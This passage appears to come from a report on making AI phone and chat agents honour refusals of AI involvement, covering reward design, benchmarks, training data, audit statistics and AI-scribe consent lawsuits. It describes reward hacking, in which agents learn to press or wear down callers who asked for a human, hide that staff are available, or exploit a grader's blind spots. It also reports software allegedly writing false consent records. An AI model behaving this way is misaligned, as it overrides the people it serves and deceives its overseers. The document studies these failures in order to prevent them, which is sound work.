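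Software can remove some bad examples before people see them. When Mazza and Levi generated cases to improve their policy checker, a model wrote each case with an intended label, and a "teacher" model applied the full policy without access to that label. They kept a case only if the two labels matched. But Claude Opus 4.8 filled both roles, so it could make the same error in applying the policy both times. The generated cases raised accuracy on three of four tasks and made no difference on the fourth, transferring customers to a human.

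Next, in *fine-tuning*, the vendor gives the model many conversations, each with a good reply, and adjusts the weights to make that reply more likely. The model learns what a good answer looks like, such as "Sure, I'll get you one." But it only imitates, so it may do badly when its own mistake leads to a situation the examples don't cover.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several replies, a *grader* gives each one a score called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *MUA-RL* (2025) applies this method to agents that use tools while talking to a user over many turns.

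The grader is often another language model that has the written rule, and somebody has to check its scores against people's. Bogavelli and colleagues did this for the graders in EVA-Bench, their test of voice agents, by having two linguists label 63 conversations for each measure. The graders scored between 0.78 and 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For three of the four measures, the linguists could see the candidate graders' answers while labelling, which may have raised the agreement. People who check a refusal grader should label the conversations before seeing its answers.

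The grader doesn't need to use judgement to tell whether a transfer happened, because it can check the phone system's record. If the AI said "I'm transferring you now" but the call was never transferred, the grader can withhold credit for that statement.

### When a prompt or a fixed rule is enough

For clear refusals, a fixed rule such as the zero key or the phrase list is better than training. Ordinary code starts the transfer and plays a recorded message, so the model cannot press the caller. The code works the same way on the first turn and the fiftieth, and an inspector can read it.

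A fixed rule can also handle some matters of judgement if a model answers narrow questions as part of it, as in Mazza and Levi's broken-down escalation rule. That version also raised the accuracy of another inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from 72% to 91%. They estimate that running it at DeepSeek's price costs about one forty-sixth as much as giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the whole rule.

A prompt is best for tone and for facts that change, such as opening hours. It may be enough if a supplier's calls are short, its model is strong and a fixed rule catches the clear refusals. But models don't follow prompts reliably. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which Claude Sonnet 4, then a leading model, failed an airline task even though its prompt contained the airline's policy.

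More recent models have related problems. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five models tasks in which the user suggested a plausible but wrong solution. Telling the models to watch for such suggestions helped only partly. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that instructions tuned for one model did not carry over to another, so a supplier that changes models may have to tune its instructions again.

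Training becomes worthwhile when the right reply depends on the whole conversation, such as when a caller is vague or a patient has refused the recording but accepted the typed note. Training can also protect callers from a deployer's careless prompt. Its main disadvantage is that the vendor has to retrain the model to correct a mistake, whereas a supplier can rewrite a prompt in minutes.

### What a common reward teaches

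Suppose the vendor gives the agent a reward of 1 for resolving a call without a human and 0 for transferring it. A caller says "I want a person." If the agent presses on, it has a 40% chance of solving her problem, and otherwise she hangs up. The average reward is therefore 0.4 for pressing on and 0 for honouring her refusal. Over thousands of practice calls, the model becomes more likely to press on, although nobody told it to ignore refusals.

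The vendor could try giving a reward of 0.5 for every transfer. Honouring the refusal would then earn 0.5, compared with 0.4 for pressing her. But if her problem is easier and pressing succeeds 70% of the time, pressing again earns more, with an average reward of 0.7.

The flat reward for transfers also encourages the agent to pass hard cases to staff. If a willing caller has a problem that the agent would solve 45% of the time, the agent gets a higher expected reward by putting her in an eight-minute queue than by trying to help. The flat reward also doesn't fix the original case if the agent can press the caller first and transfer her when that fails. Pressing then has an expected reward of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, compared with 0.5 for an immediate transfer.

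A better reward keeps the original 1 and 0, and subtracts 1 if the agent continues working on the problem after a refusal. The table assumes that callers hang up if the agent fails to help them.

| Reward | Pressing a refuser, 40% chance | Pressing a refuser, 70% chance | Honouring the refusal | Trying to help a willing caller, 45% chance | Transferring her at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a resolution, 0 for a transfer | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
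| 1 for a resolution, 0.5 for a transfer | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0, minus 1 for pressing after a refusal | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

The penalty makes pressing a losing choice at either chance of success, and it doesn't change how the agent treats willing callers. But it works only if the grader recognises refusals. If the grader catches a share *r* of them, pressing succeeds with probability *s*, and the penalty is *P*, pressing pays

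*s* − *r* × *P*

With *s* at 70%, *r* at 60% and a penalty of 1, the expected reward for pressing is 0.1, which is again higher than the reward for honouring the refusal. A penalty of 2 lowers it to −0.5.

The vendor can't just set an enormous penalty, because the grader will sometimes flag a refusal when the caller hasn't made one. If this happens in 5% of conversations with willing callers, a penalty of 2 takes 0.1 off the average reward for helping them. A penalty of 20 takes off 1, and the agent would then get the most reward by transferring everyone. No penalty helps with refusals that the grader never recognises. If the grader misses every refusal in Polish, the agent may learn to press Polish speakers to keep dealing with it.

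The agent can also avoid the penalty by making refusals rarer, for instance by not mentioning that a person is available. The supplier can prevent this by mentioning it in a recorded opening that the model can't change. The penalty doesn't help a caller who is willing to deal with the AI but whose bill it can't correct, because the agent still gets no reward for transferring her. A small reward for transfers that a reviewer judges necessary would help.

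### What existing tests reward

In *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test, an agent serves the customers of an online shop or an airline. The agent is instructed to transfer a customer to a person "if and only if the request cannot be handled" by the agent. Read literally, this rule forbids transferring a customer who wants to return a lamp and asks for a person, because the agent can process returns.

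The scoring has much the same effect. *MAD-OPD* (2026) explains that an agent passes a task in the test's second version only if the company's database ends up exactly as the task requires. A transfer doesn't change the database, so an agent that put the customer through to a person would leave the return undone and presumably fail.

The transfer rule makes sense in a test of whether an agent can do the work, because without it the agent could hand everything to a human. Sierra, which publishes the test's code, is the vendor that is paid only when its AI completes a task, but nothing suggests that its pricing influenced the rule.

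Later versions keep the rule or strengthen it. *τ²-Bench* (2025) adds a telecom company whose agent must also try its best to resolve the issue before transferring anyone. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the tasks it takes from that test into requests the agent must deny and changes it must make. A customer who refuses to deal with the agent fits neither group. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), simulated customers have instructions for what to do after a transfer, but their goal is to continue until the task is complete.

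*MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026) extends the tests to voice and adds prompts that discourage "premature escalation". One of its measures counts how often customers have to repeat or correct themselves. This might detect an agent that ignores "I want a person", although the paper's examples concern misheard details. One of XYEval's telecom examples treats the customer's demand for a human as bad advice that the agent should resist.

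Such rules can reach real products, because developers also use these tests for training. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* describes work that generates training conversations in τ-bench's shop and airline. Zhou and colleagues show how tuning an agent for a higher score could give it the same habit. They ran programs that rewrite an agent's instructions and keep the new version if the agent solves more practice tasks. One program began with the words "Solve the task" and worked with the model GPT-6-Luna on a third version of the test. It produced ten rules, and the ninth forbids a transfer merely because "the user requests a human" if the AI can still resolve the issue. The new instructions did not improve performance on the final test. A supplier that tunes its prompts automatically should therefore read the new prompts before using them.

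EVA-Bench comes closest to testing refusals of AI. Its sample airline policy has the AI offer a live agent to any passenger who explicitly asks for one, and a grader checks whether the AI follows its policy. But in some scenarios the simulated caller must decline every transfer, even if the AI can't continue without one. The caller says something like "No thanks, that won't work for me" and then hangs up. This helps make trials repeatable, but a person who refuses AI would want the transfer.

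Under the three-repetition rule in SCOPE, Mazza and Levi's policy checker, an agent must not transfer a customer until the third request. The rule has no stated exception for someone who asks for a human. In 70 of the 286 test conversations, the agent transferred the customer before the third request, and the software under test has to mark that as wrong. A vendor that used this rule to grade its agent during training would teach it to ignore a caller's first two requests for a person. An exception for explicit requests for a human would solve this.

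None of these tests measures whether an agent honours a refusal of AI as such.

### A training set

A first training set for the billing agent might contain 6,000 conversations, divided roughly like this:

| Type | Number | Example | Good reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | 800 | "Get this thing off my phone" | Start the transfer |
| Refusal of one function | 400 | "Don't record me" | Stop recording, say so, and carry on with the bill |
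| Vague objection | 600 | "Oh no, not one of these" | Say once how to reach a person |
| Withdrawn refusal | 300 | "Actually, just email me the bill while I wait" | Email it and keep her place in the queue |
| Refusal in an emergency | 400 | "No machines. I can smell gas" | Tell her to leave and ring the emergency number, and alert staff |
| Hostile deployer instruction | 500 | The prompt contains "Say all our staff are busy" | Leave out the lie, and name another way to reach a person |
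| Look-alike | 1,000 | "I want a person added to my account" | Carry on |
| Ordinary call | 2,000 | "You've charged me twice for March" | Carry on |

Half of the training conversations contain an objection, compared with 6% in the earlier example of 10,000 calls. The model needs the extra practice, but it could start to detect refusals where there are none, so the other half contains no objections. The best look-alikes among them differ from a real refusal by only a few words.

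In the training examples where the caller withdraws her refusal, she should change her mind without any pressure. If the agent persuades her to change it, the conversation belongs in the training set as an example of a bad reply.

To train the model on hostile instructions, the vendor should pair the same caller's words with different prompts. One prompt might contain the lie about busy staff, and another might contain the true statement that the office is closed and transfers are impossible. A model trained only on the lie might learn to distrust every deployer.

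Every type of refusal should appear in each language that many customers speak. Native speakers should write the refusals, because a literal translation of "get this thing off my phone" may be something nobody would say. Some callers should switch languages halfway through the call.

At least a quarter of the conversations should be long. In some, the caller refuses on her fortieth turn after a friendly start. In others, she refuses early and the agent has to keep honouring her refusal. For instance, if she asks "Are you still there?" after seven minutes of waiting, the agent should tell her that she is still in the queue and leave the bill alone.

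The vendor should keep about a fifth of the set out of training and use it to test the model. This fifth should consist of whole scenarios, because training on one version of a scenario makes a reworded version easy for the model.

### How well the training may hold

No published experiment appears to have trained a model to honour refusals of AI involvement and then tested it in long conversations or under hostile instructions. Evidence on related behaviour suggests that such training would work imperfectly.

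Agents are much better at completing a task once than at completing it every time. Bogavelli and colleagues ran each scenario several times and compared how often a system passed at least once with its estimated chance of passing on every attempt. The median gap was 44 percentage points on their accuracy score. An agent that honours 90% of refusals has a 59% chance of honouring five in a row.

Deng and colleagues found that chatbots fail more often in heated conversations. This finding is harder to apply because their simulated users were designed to become more emotional as the conversation went on, so the results don't separate the effect of anger from that of length. A call in which someone has argued with the agent for ten minutes would be both heated and long.

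The evidence on conflicting instructions comes mainly from XYEval. When customers in the τ²-bench tasks added a misleading suggestion, the five models' scores fell by between 11% (Claude Opus 4.8) and 37% (Gemini 3.5 Flash), even though the customers had instructions to give way if the agent objected. Scores fell further when customers demanded a detailed explanation before giving way. The drops also tended to be larger on tests that were easier for the models, so Wu and colleagues doubt that greater capability alone will solve the problem.

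The training set should include customers who are wrong about how to fix their problem, so that the model learns to correct them without arguing about whether they want to talk to an AI. Training agents to resist customers in general would be a mistake, because they may then treat "I want a person" as one more bad idea. An agent that gives in to anyone who sounds confident will honour refusals, but it may also sell a passenger a pointless upgrade.

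The conflicts in XYEval are between what a customer suggests and what the customer needs. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules about prompts in which the deployer tells an agent to stall, but XYEval doesn't show what an agent will do when given such a prompt, so the vendor has to test that itself.

The fixed rule should also stay in place after training. Suppose the phrase list and the zero key catch 70% of refusals, and the trained model honours 90% of the rest. The system then fails to honour 3% of refusals, compared with 10% if the model worked alone. The real figure would probably be higher, because refusals that the list misses are often harder for the model too.

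## Checking that refusals are honoured

A deployer has to check its system in use to learn how often it fails people who refuse AI. Tests before release cover only the refusals that testers thought of, and callers will object in other ways. A new prompt, a model update or a cut in phone staff can also stop callers from reaching a person by a route that worked last month.

### Six measures

In the table, *R* is the number of conversations in which someone refused the AI, including refusals that the system missed.

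| Measure | Formula | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of refusals honoured | Refusals honoured ÷ *R* | Leaving out the refusals that the system missed |
| AI turns after a refusal | Number of AI messages after the refusal, for each conversation | An average, which can hide a few very long conversations |
| Time to a human | Time when a human accepts the case − time of the refusal | Leaving out people who never reached anyone |
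| Share abandoned while waiting | People who left the queue before a human answered ÷ people who joined it | Counting people who chose a callback as having left |
| False alarm rate | Conversations wrongly treated as objections ÷ all conversations without one | Dividing by the number of flags, which gives a different figure |
| Outcome gap | Share of other people's problems solved − share of refusers' problems solved | Refusers may bring harder problems |

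The energy supplier has to define "honoured" before it counts honoured refusals. A workable definition is that the AI stopped the function the caller refused, didn't try to change her mind, and put her in a queue or arranged another route that worked, so a callback that nobody made counts as a failure.

A good reply to "I want a person" takes about two AI messages. If 95 callers get two messages and five get 20, the average is 2.9, which looks harmless. The supplier should therefore report the share of callers who got more than two messages, as well as the average.

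A supplier can make waiting times look shorter by leaving out callers who hang up. Suppose 100 callers refuse the AI. Seventy reach a clerk within 15 minutes, five reach one later, and 25 hang up. The supplier could truthfully report that 93% of callers who reached a clerk did so within 15 minutes, though only 70% of those who refused the AI did.

The results also depend on which months are measured. The US tax agency, the IRS, publishes a "level of service", roughly the share of callers trying to reach a human who succeed. Accounting Today's *IRS inaccurately reported short wait times* reports that this ranged from 48% in June 2024 to 92% in January 2024 for one group of phone lines. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, recommended publishing the level of service and average waits for the whole year. The IRS disagreed, arguing that the level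 of service doesn't show what taxpayers experience. That criticism is fair, but it isn't a good reason to withhold the average waits.

To measure the outcome gap between refusers and other callers, the supplier has to compare similar problems. Suppose it solves 70% of disputed bills and 95% of meter-reading problems, whoever is calling. If 80 of 100 refusers and 200 of 1,000 other callers have a disputed bill, and the rest have meter-reading problems, it solves 75% of refusers' problems and 90% of everyone else's. This 15-point gap disappears when the supplier compares the two groups on each type of problem separately. A gap that remained would suggest that refusers were getting worse service.

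### Why containment rate can't replace them

Suppose two voice agents each take 1,000 calls and pass 200 to a human, so both have a containment rate of 80%. One solves 780 of the remaining 800 calls, while the other solves 500 and the other 300 callers give up.

Ignoring refusals can raise the containment rate. If 80 of 1,000 callers ask for a person and the agent wears down 30 of them until they hang up, the rate is three percentage points higher than if it had transferred those 30.

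Counting repeat calls within a week helps, but some people with a wrong bill will pay it without calling back. To find them, the supplier has to check a sample of bills or ask the customers.

### Four ways of checking

| Method | What it does well | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Test callers | The tester knows exactly when and how she refused | How real customers word their objections, or what happens to a case that lasts for weeks |
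| Log sampling | It covers real conversations and gives a rate | Conversations that nobody recorded, and what a silent caller wanted |
| Complaints | They reveal failures that nobody thought to test | How common a failure is, and what happened to people who didn't complain |
| Interviews with people who left | They explain why people hung up | The views of people who don't answer, and details that people have forgotten |

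Test callers should use ordinary phone numbers and realistic accounts, so that the supplier's staff and software can't recognise them. The callers should also vary their wording, the time of day and the point at which they refuse. If 300 test calls each occupy a clerk for 30 seconds, they take two and a half hours of staff time in total.

TIGTA has used several of these methods in its audits of the IRS. Those audits concern the quality of service in general, but a regulator could check refusals of AI in the same way.

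An auditor can test a chatbot by typing in questions and reading the answers. The Trusted Professional, an accountants' publication, reports that TIGTA found 29 responses and 44 keywords or questions where the IRS chatbot gave too little information or didn't recognise the inquiry. The agency can use these findings to decide what to fix. To calculate a failure rate, an auditor also needs to know the number of attempts and roughly how often taxpayers ask each question.

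For *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), TIGTA sampled recorded calls to two IRS phone lines. Auditors listened to 200 calls from February to May 2025 and judged that 52 callers, or 26%, did not receive good service. Journal of Accountancy reported these figures in *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*. The two lines took 3.8 million calls in that period, so TIGTA estimated that about a million taxpayers got poor service. If the sample was a simple random one, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 780,000 to 1.2 million.

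An auditor can use complaints to decide where to sample. During the 2024 tax season, TIGTA received almost 250 complaints about IRS phone staff, including some from callers who couldn't speak to a supervisor. Accounting Today's *Most IRS phone reps are polite and professional, says TIGTA* reports that 51 of the 831 calls reviewed afterwards, or 6%, involved unprofessional interactions. The complaints alone could not have established that rate.

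People who leave are the hardest to study, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which represents taxpayers within the IRS, points out that the agency's post-call survey misses people whose calls dropped or went to the wrong place. The Service also asked the IRS to adopt a measure of people's experience with chatbots and voicebots by the end of the 2026 fiscal year. TIGTA (2025) made no recommendation on tracking dropped calls because its auditors were already doing other work on the phone service.

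The supplier can have a member of staff ring people who hung up just after hearing "I'm an AI system". Suppose 40 out of 100 answer, and 12 of them say they wanted a person. That is 30% of those who answered, but the figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 12% to 72%, depending on what the other 60 wanted. Some people avoid the AI by never calling, so they don't appear in the logs. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes an anonymous New Yorker who would rather sit in traffic for three hours than return a pharmacy's call and deal with its AI phone system. Local advice centres or patient groups may be able to find such people.

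### How many test calls are enough

Suppose testers make 300 calls, refuse the AI in each, and the voice agent fails to honour 12 of the refusals. The failure rate in the test is 4%, but another 300 calls would probably give a slightly different number. A *95% confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty. The method that produces it gives a range containing the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For small percentages, the Wilson formula works well:

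(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the failure rate in the test (0.04), *n* is the number of calls (300), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The numerator is 0.0464 ± 0.0231 and the denominator is 1.0128, so the interval runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%. If 1,000 real callers refuse the AI each month, the agent could be failing to honour the refusals of about 23 to 69 of them.

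A perfect score doesn't prove that the agent never fails. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300 calls. As a rule of thumb, when a test of *n* calls has no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. To show that the agent fails to honour fewer than one refusal in 1,000, the supplier would need about 3,000 calls with no failures.

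These calculations allow only for chance. If one tester with a clear voice makes all 300 calls from a quiet office, the supplier learns little about callers on a bus.

### Objections that the system didn't flag

Test calls cover only the wording that testers use, so the supplier also has to look for missed objections in real conversations. In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, the classifier flagged 1,010, which included 540 objections. It missed 60 objections in the other 8,990.

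A manager who reviews only the flagged conversations will find 540 of the 600 objections, because the 60 that were missed are in conversations nobody read. If the agent handled all 540 well, the manager will report that it honoured 100% of objections, but the true figure is 90%.

A random sample of 500 of the 8,990 unflagged conversations would contain about three of the 60 missed objections (500 × 60/8,990 ≈ 3.3). Finding three would show that the classifier misses some objections, but would give only a rough estimate of how many. The 95% interval would be about 18 to 157, so the classifier could be catching anywhere from 77% to 97% of all objections. There is also about a 3% chance that the sample would contain none.

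Reviewers can learn more from the same amount of reading by focusing on conversations where missed objections are likely. Suppose 900 of the unflagged conversations ended with an early hang-up, and these contain 40 of the 60 missed objections. If reviewers read 250 of these and 250 of the others, they should find about 11 missed objections in the first group and perhaps one in the second. They then have to scale up each group separately. Finding 11 in 250 gives an estimate of 40 among the 900, and finding one in 250 gives an estimate of 32 among the other 8,090, for a total of 72. Treating all 500 as one random sample would give an estimate of 216, more than three times the true number.

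An AI can help search the logs, but not reliably enough to replace human reviewers. On Mazza and Levi's escalation test, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 was right 89% of the time. If a checker were 89% accurate on unflagged conversations both with and without objections, it would find about 53 of the 60 missed objections and wrongly pick out about 980 other conversations. Reviewers would then read roughly 1,040 conversations instead of 8,990. They should still read a sample of the rest, because the checker may miss the same unusual wording as the classifier.

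If a caller said "no AI", a person should do this review. Running her call through an AI checker would continue what she refused.

### Breaking down the results

The supplier should also work out the failure rate for each group of callers. Suppose 270 of the 300 test calls are in English and 30 are in Polish, with six failures in each language. The rate is 2% for English and 20% for Polish. With only 30 calls, the interval for Polish is wide, from about 10% to 37%, but even its lower end is more than twice the overall rate of 4%. If all 30 Polish calls had succeeded, the true failure rate could still have been almost 10%. The supplier therefore needs enough test calls from each group it wants to assess.

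Sometimes a group has no way to refuse in its own words. TIGTA (2026) recommended that the IRS let people enter keywords or questions in the Spanish version of a tax-collection chatbot, as they already could in English. Without that feature, users of the Spanish version can't type "I want a person", so an auditor who searched the logs for such requests would find none in Spanish and might wrongly conclude that Spanish speakers were happier with the chatbot.

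The supplier should also compare channels, because an agent that honours "no AI" in a chat window may mishear it on the phone. Customers' accounts often include age but usually not disability, which the supplier shouldn't guess from someone's voice. It can instead pay disabled people, including people who stammer or use a relay service, to make test calls. Lawrence and colleagues point to difficulties with ambient scribes in clinic visits that aren't in English or involve several people. An auditor should check what happens when a patient accepts the scribe but his wife doesn't.

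### People who refused recording

*Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* proposes using AI scribes' transcripts for clinical audit and patient safety. A clinic could learn a great deal about recorded visits this way, but nothing about the patients who refused a scribe. If it relied on the transcripts, it couldn't tell whether those patients were getting worse care.

The clinic can check on them without recording anyone:

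- Staff note the time of the refusal and the function refused, but nothing else from the conversation.
- An auditor compares the list of refusals with the vendor's list of audio files. A file that continues after a refusal is a failure, and the auditor can see this from its times without listening to it.
- Actors posing as patients refuse the scribe, and the auditor then looks for a recording.
- A clinician compares a sample of refusers' ordinary notes with those of similar patients, using the access rules that apply to any clinical audit.
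- A member of staff asks patients afterwards whether the doctor respected their choice. Answering is optional.

The log also has to separate patients who refused from patients who were never asked. Some doctors in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* avoided introducing the scribe in certain visits. If the clinic counts every unrecorded visit as a refusal, it will overstate how many patients refuse.

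The supplier can test its phone line the same way. A tester says "don't record", finishes the call, and tells an auditor when it took place. The auditor then checks whether a recording exists.

### The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

Records of consent need checking as much as records of refusal. Jose Saucedo learned from his medical notes that an ambient scribe had recorded his July 2025 appointment at a San Diego clinic. On 26 November 2025 he filed a proposed class action against the clinic's owner, Sharp HealthCare.

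de Marco (2025), in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, sets out the allegations. Sharp began using a scribe made by Abridge in April 2025, and the complaint alleges that patients never learned of the recordings or had a chance to opt out. It also alleges that the software automatically added statements to patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented". According to the complaint, the clinic apologised to Saucedo and told him that the vendor might keep the audio for about a month. The complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients.

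Sisson's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* reports that Sharp called patient safety and privacy its "top priorities" but said it could not comment on pending litigation. Abridge did not respond to Sisson's request for comment, though its website advises clinicians to follow their organisation's guidelines on consent and suggests wording for requesting it. Saucedo wants damages, corrected records and an order against using the scribe without proper consent.

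No court appears to have ruled on whether the allegations against Sharp are true. The case was still open when EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* covered a later suit against two other Californian health systems. TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* dates that suit to 8 April 2026. In November 2026, Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* reported a similar suit against Dayton Children's Hospital, which strongly disputes the claims.

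If the allegation about the charts is correct, the software that needed patients' consent also generated the statements recording it, and an auditor who counted those statements could have wrongly concluded that Sharp had asked the patients for consent. *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* (2025), by the law firm Fisher Phillips, advises businesses to turn off automatic consent text, require manual confirmation, and keep the record of consent separate from the note.

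Better evidence comes from the patient. KFF Health News notes that clinics commonly accept spoken consent, so the doctor's word may be the only evidence of it. UC San Diego Health told Sisson that it requires written consent once a year and spoken consent from everyone in the room at each visit. A patient could also tap "yes" or "no" on a tablet before the scribe starts. The tablet should store the time, because an entry made after the recording began can't show that anyone asked first.

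The clinic can test its records by having staff phone 200 patients whose charts say they consented. If 20 say that nobody asked them, the rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%. Some will have forgotten being asked, so staff should ask the same question of patients who signed a consent form. If 3% of those patients say that nobody asked them, forgetting probably doesn't explain the whole 10%.

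Patients may find it difficult to check the record themselves. The American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge treated exam-room audio as administrative material, much like a doctor's handwritten notes. Even where patients are allowed to obtain the audio, the vendor may already have deleted it.

### Who should check

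| Auditor | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | All event logs, queue times, complaints, and a sample of conversations | It saves money when people don't reach staff |
| Developer | The model and prompt versions, the results of transfer commands, and failed conversations without names | Its fees may depend on keeping people with the AI |
| Regulator | Power to demand original logs, recordings and staffing records | It may check only once every few years |
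| Outside group, such as a university or disability charity | Nothing for test calls, and anonymised event logs for anything more | The deployer can refuse it access |

The deployer should do the routine checks, since it has the most data and can act on them fastest. The person in charge of these checks should not have a target for keeping calls within the automated system. A developer is better placed to notice when one update has broken transfers to human staff for 50 clients. At least once a year, an outsider should make test calls and compare the results with the deployer's own figures.

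Auditors need the original logs as well as management's summaries. TIGTA (2026) examined the chat service of an IRS debt-collection unit and found reports that listed one worker as handling as many as 603 live chats at once. The IRS had expanded the service without setting any performance measures. According to The Trusted Professional, the agency still considered the chat applications a pilot, though it had introduced live chat in 2017 and expanded its chatbots in 2021. In CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, an IRS commissioner acknowledges the findings on measurement and data, and says the programme serves millions of taxpayers a year. Deployers should choose performance measures before launch, because a pilot can last for years.

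A regulator can start checking without any logs. Under New York City's proposed rules, as Brinsa describes them, a business that uses an automated system and offers no way to reach a person would be presumed in violation unless it could show otherwise. An inspector could find out whether there is a way to reach a person by making a few phone calls. In California, test calls could give prosecutors the reason they need to request a company's phone records under AB 1609.

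### When to fix it and when to switch it off

The deployer should decide before an audit what result will require action. Suppose the supplier's limit is a 2% failure rate. Twelve failures in 300 calls exceed it, because even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 2.3%. Seven failures give an interval of about 1.1% to 4.7%, which includes the limit, so the supplier should make more calls while it investigates the seven. It should fix any failure whose cause it finds, even if the overall rate is acceptable.

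Some failures are serious enough that one confirmed case should be reason to switch off the function until someone finds the cause:

- The AI tells a caller that it is human.
- A recording continues after the person refused it.
- The software records consent that nobody gave.
- The AI keeps someone in danger from reaching help.

A human clerk who makes such a mistake may make it only once, but software will probably repeat it whenever the same conditions arise.

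Doctors can type their notes if an ambient scribe is switched off, but switching off a voice agent could leave thousands of callers with nobody to answer them. The supplier therefore needs a fallback, such as a simple phone menu that connects callers to staff or takes callback requests. If only the agent's Polish version fails, the supplier can send Polish speakers straight to a human and leave the English version running.

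After a repair, someone other than the team that made it should repeat the test. The IRS cleared the full voicemail boxes on its local phone lines during an earlier audit, and the inspector general gave it credit. When a reporter for The Washington Times (2024) called the Philadelphia line, the mailbox was full again.
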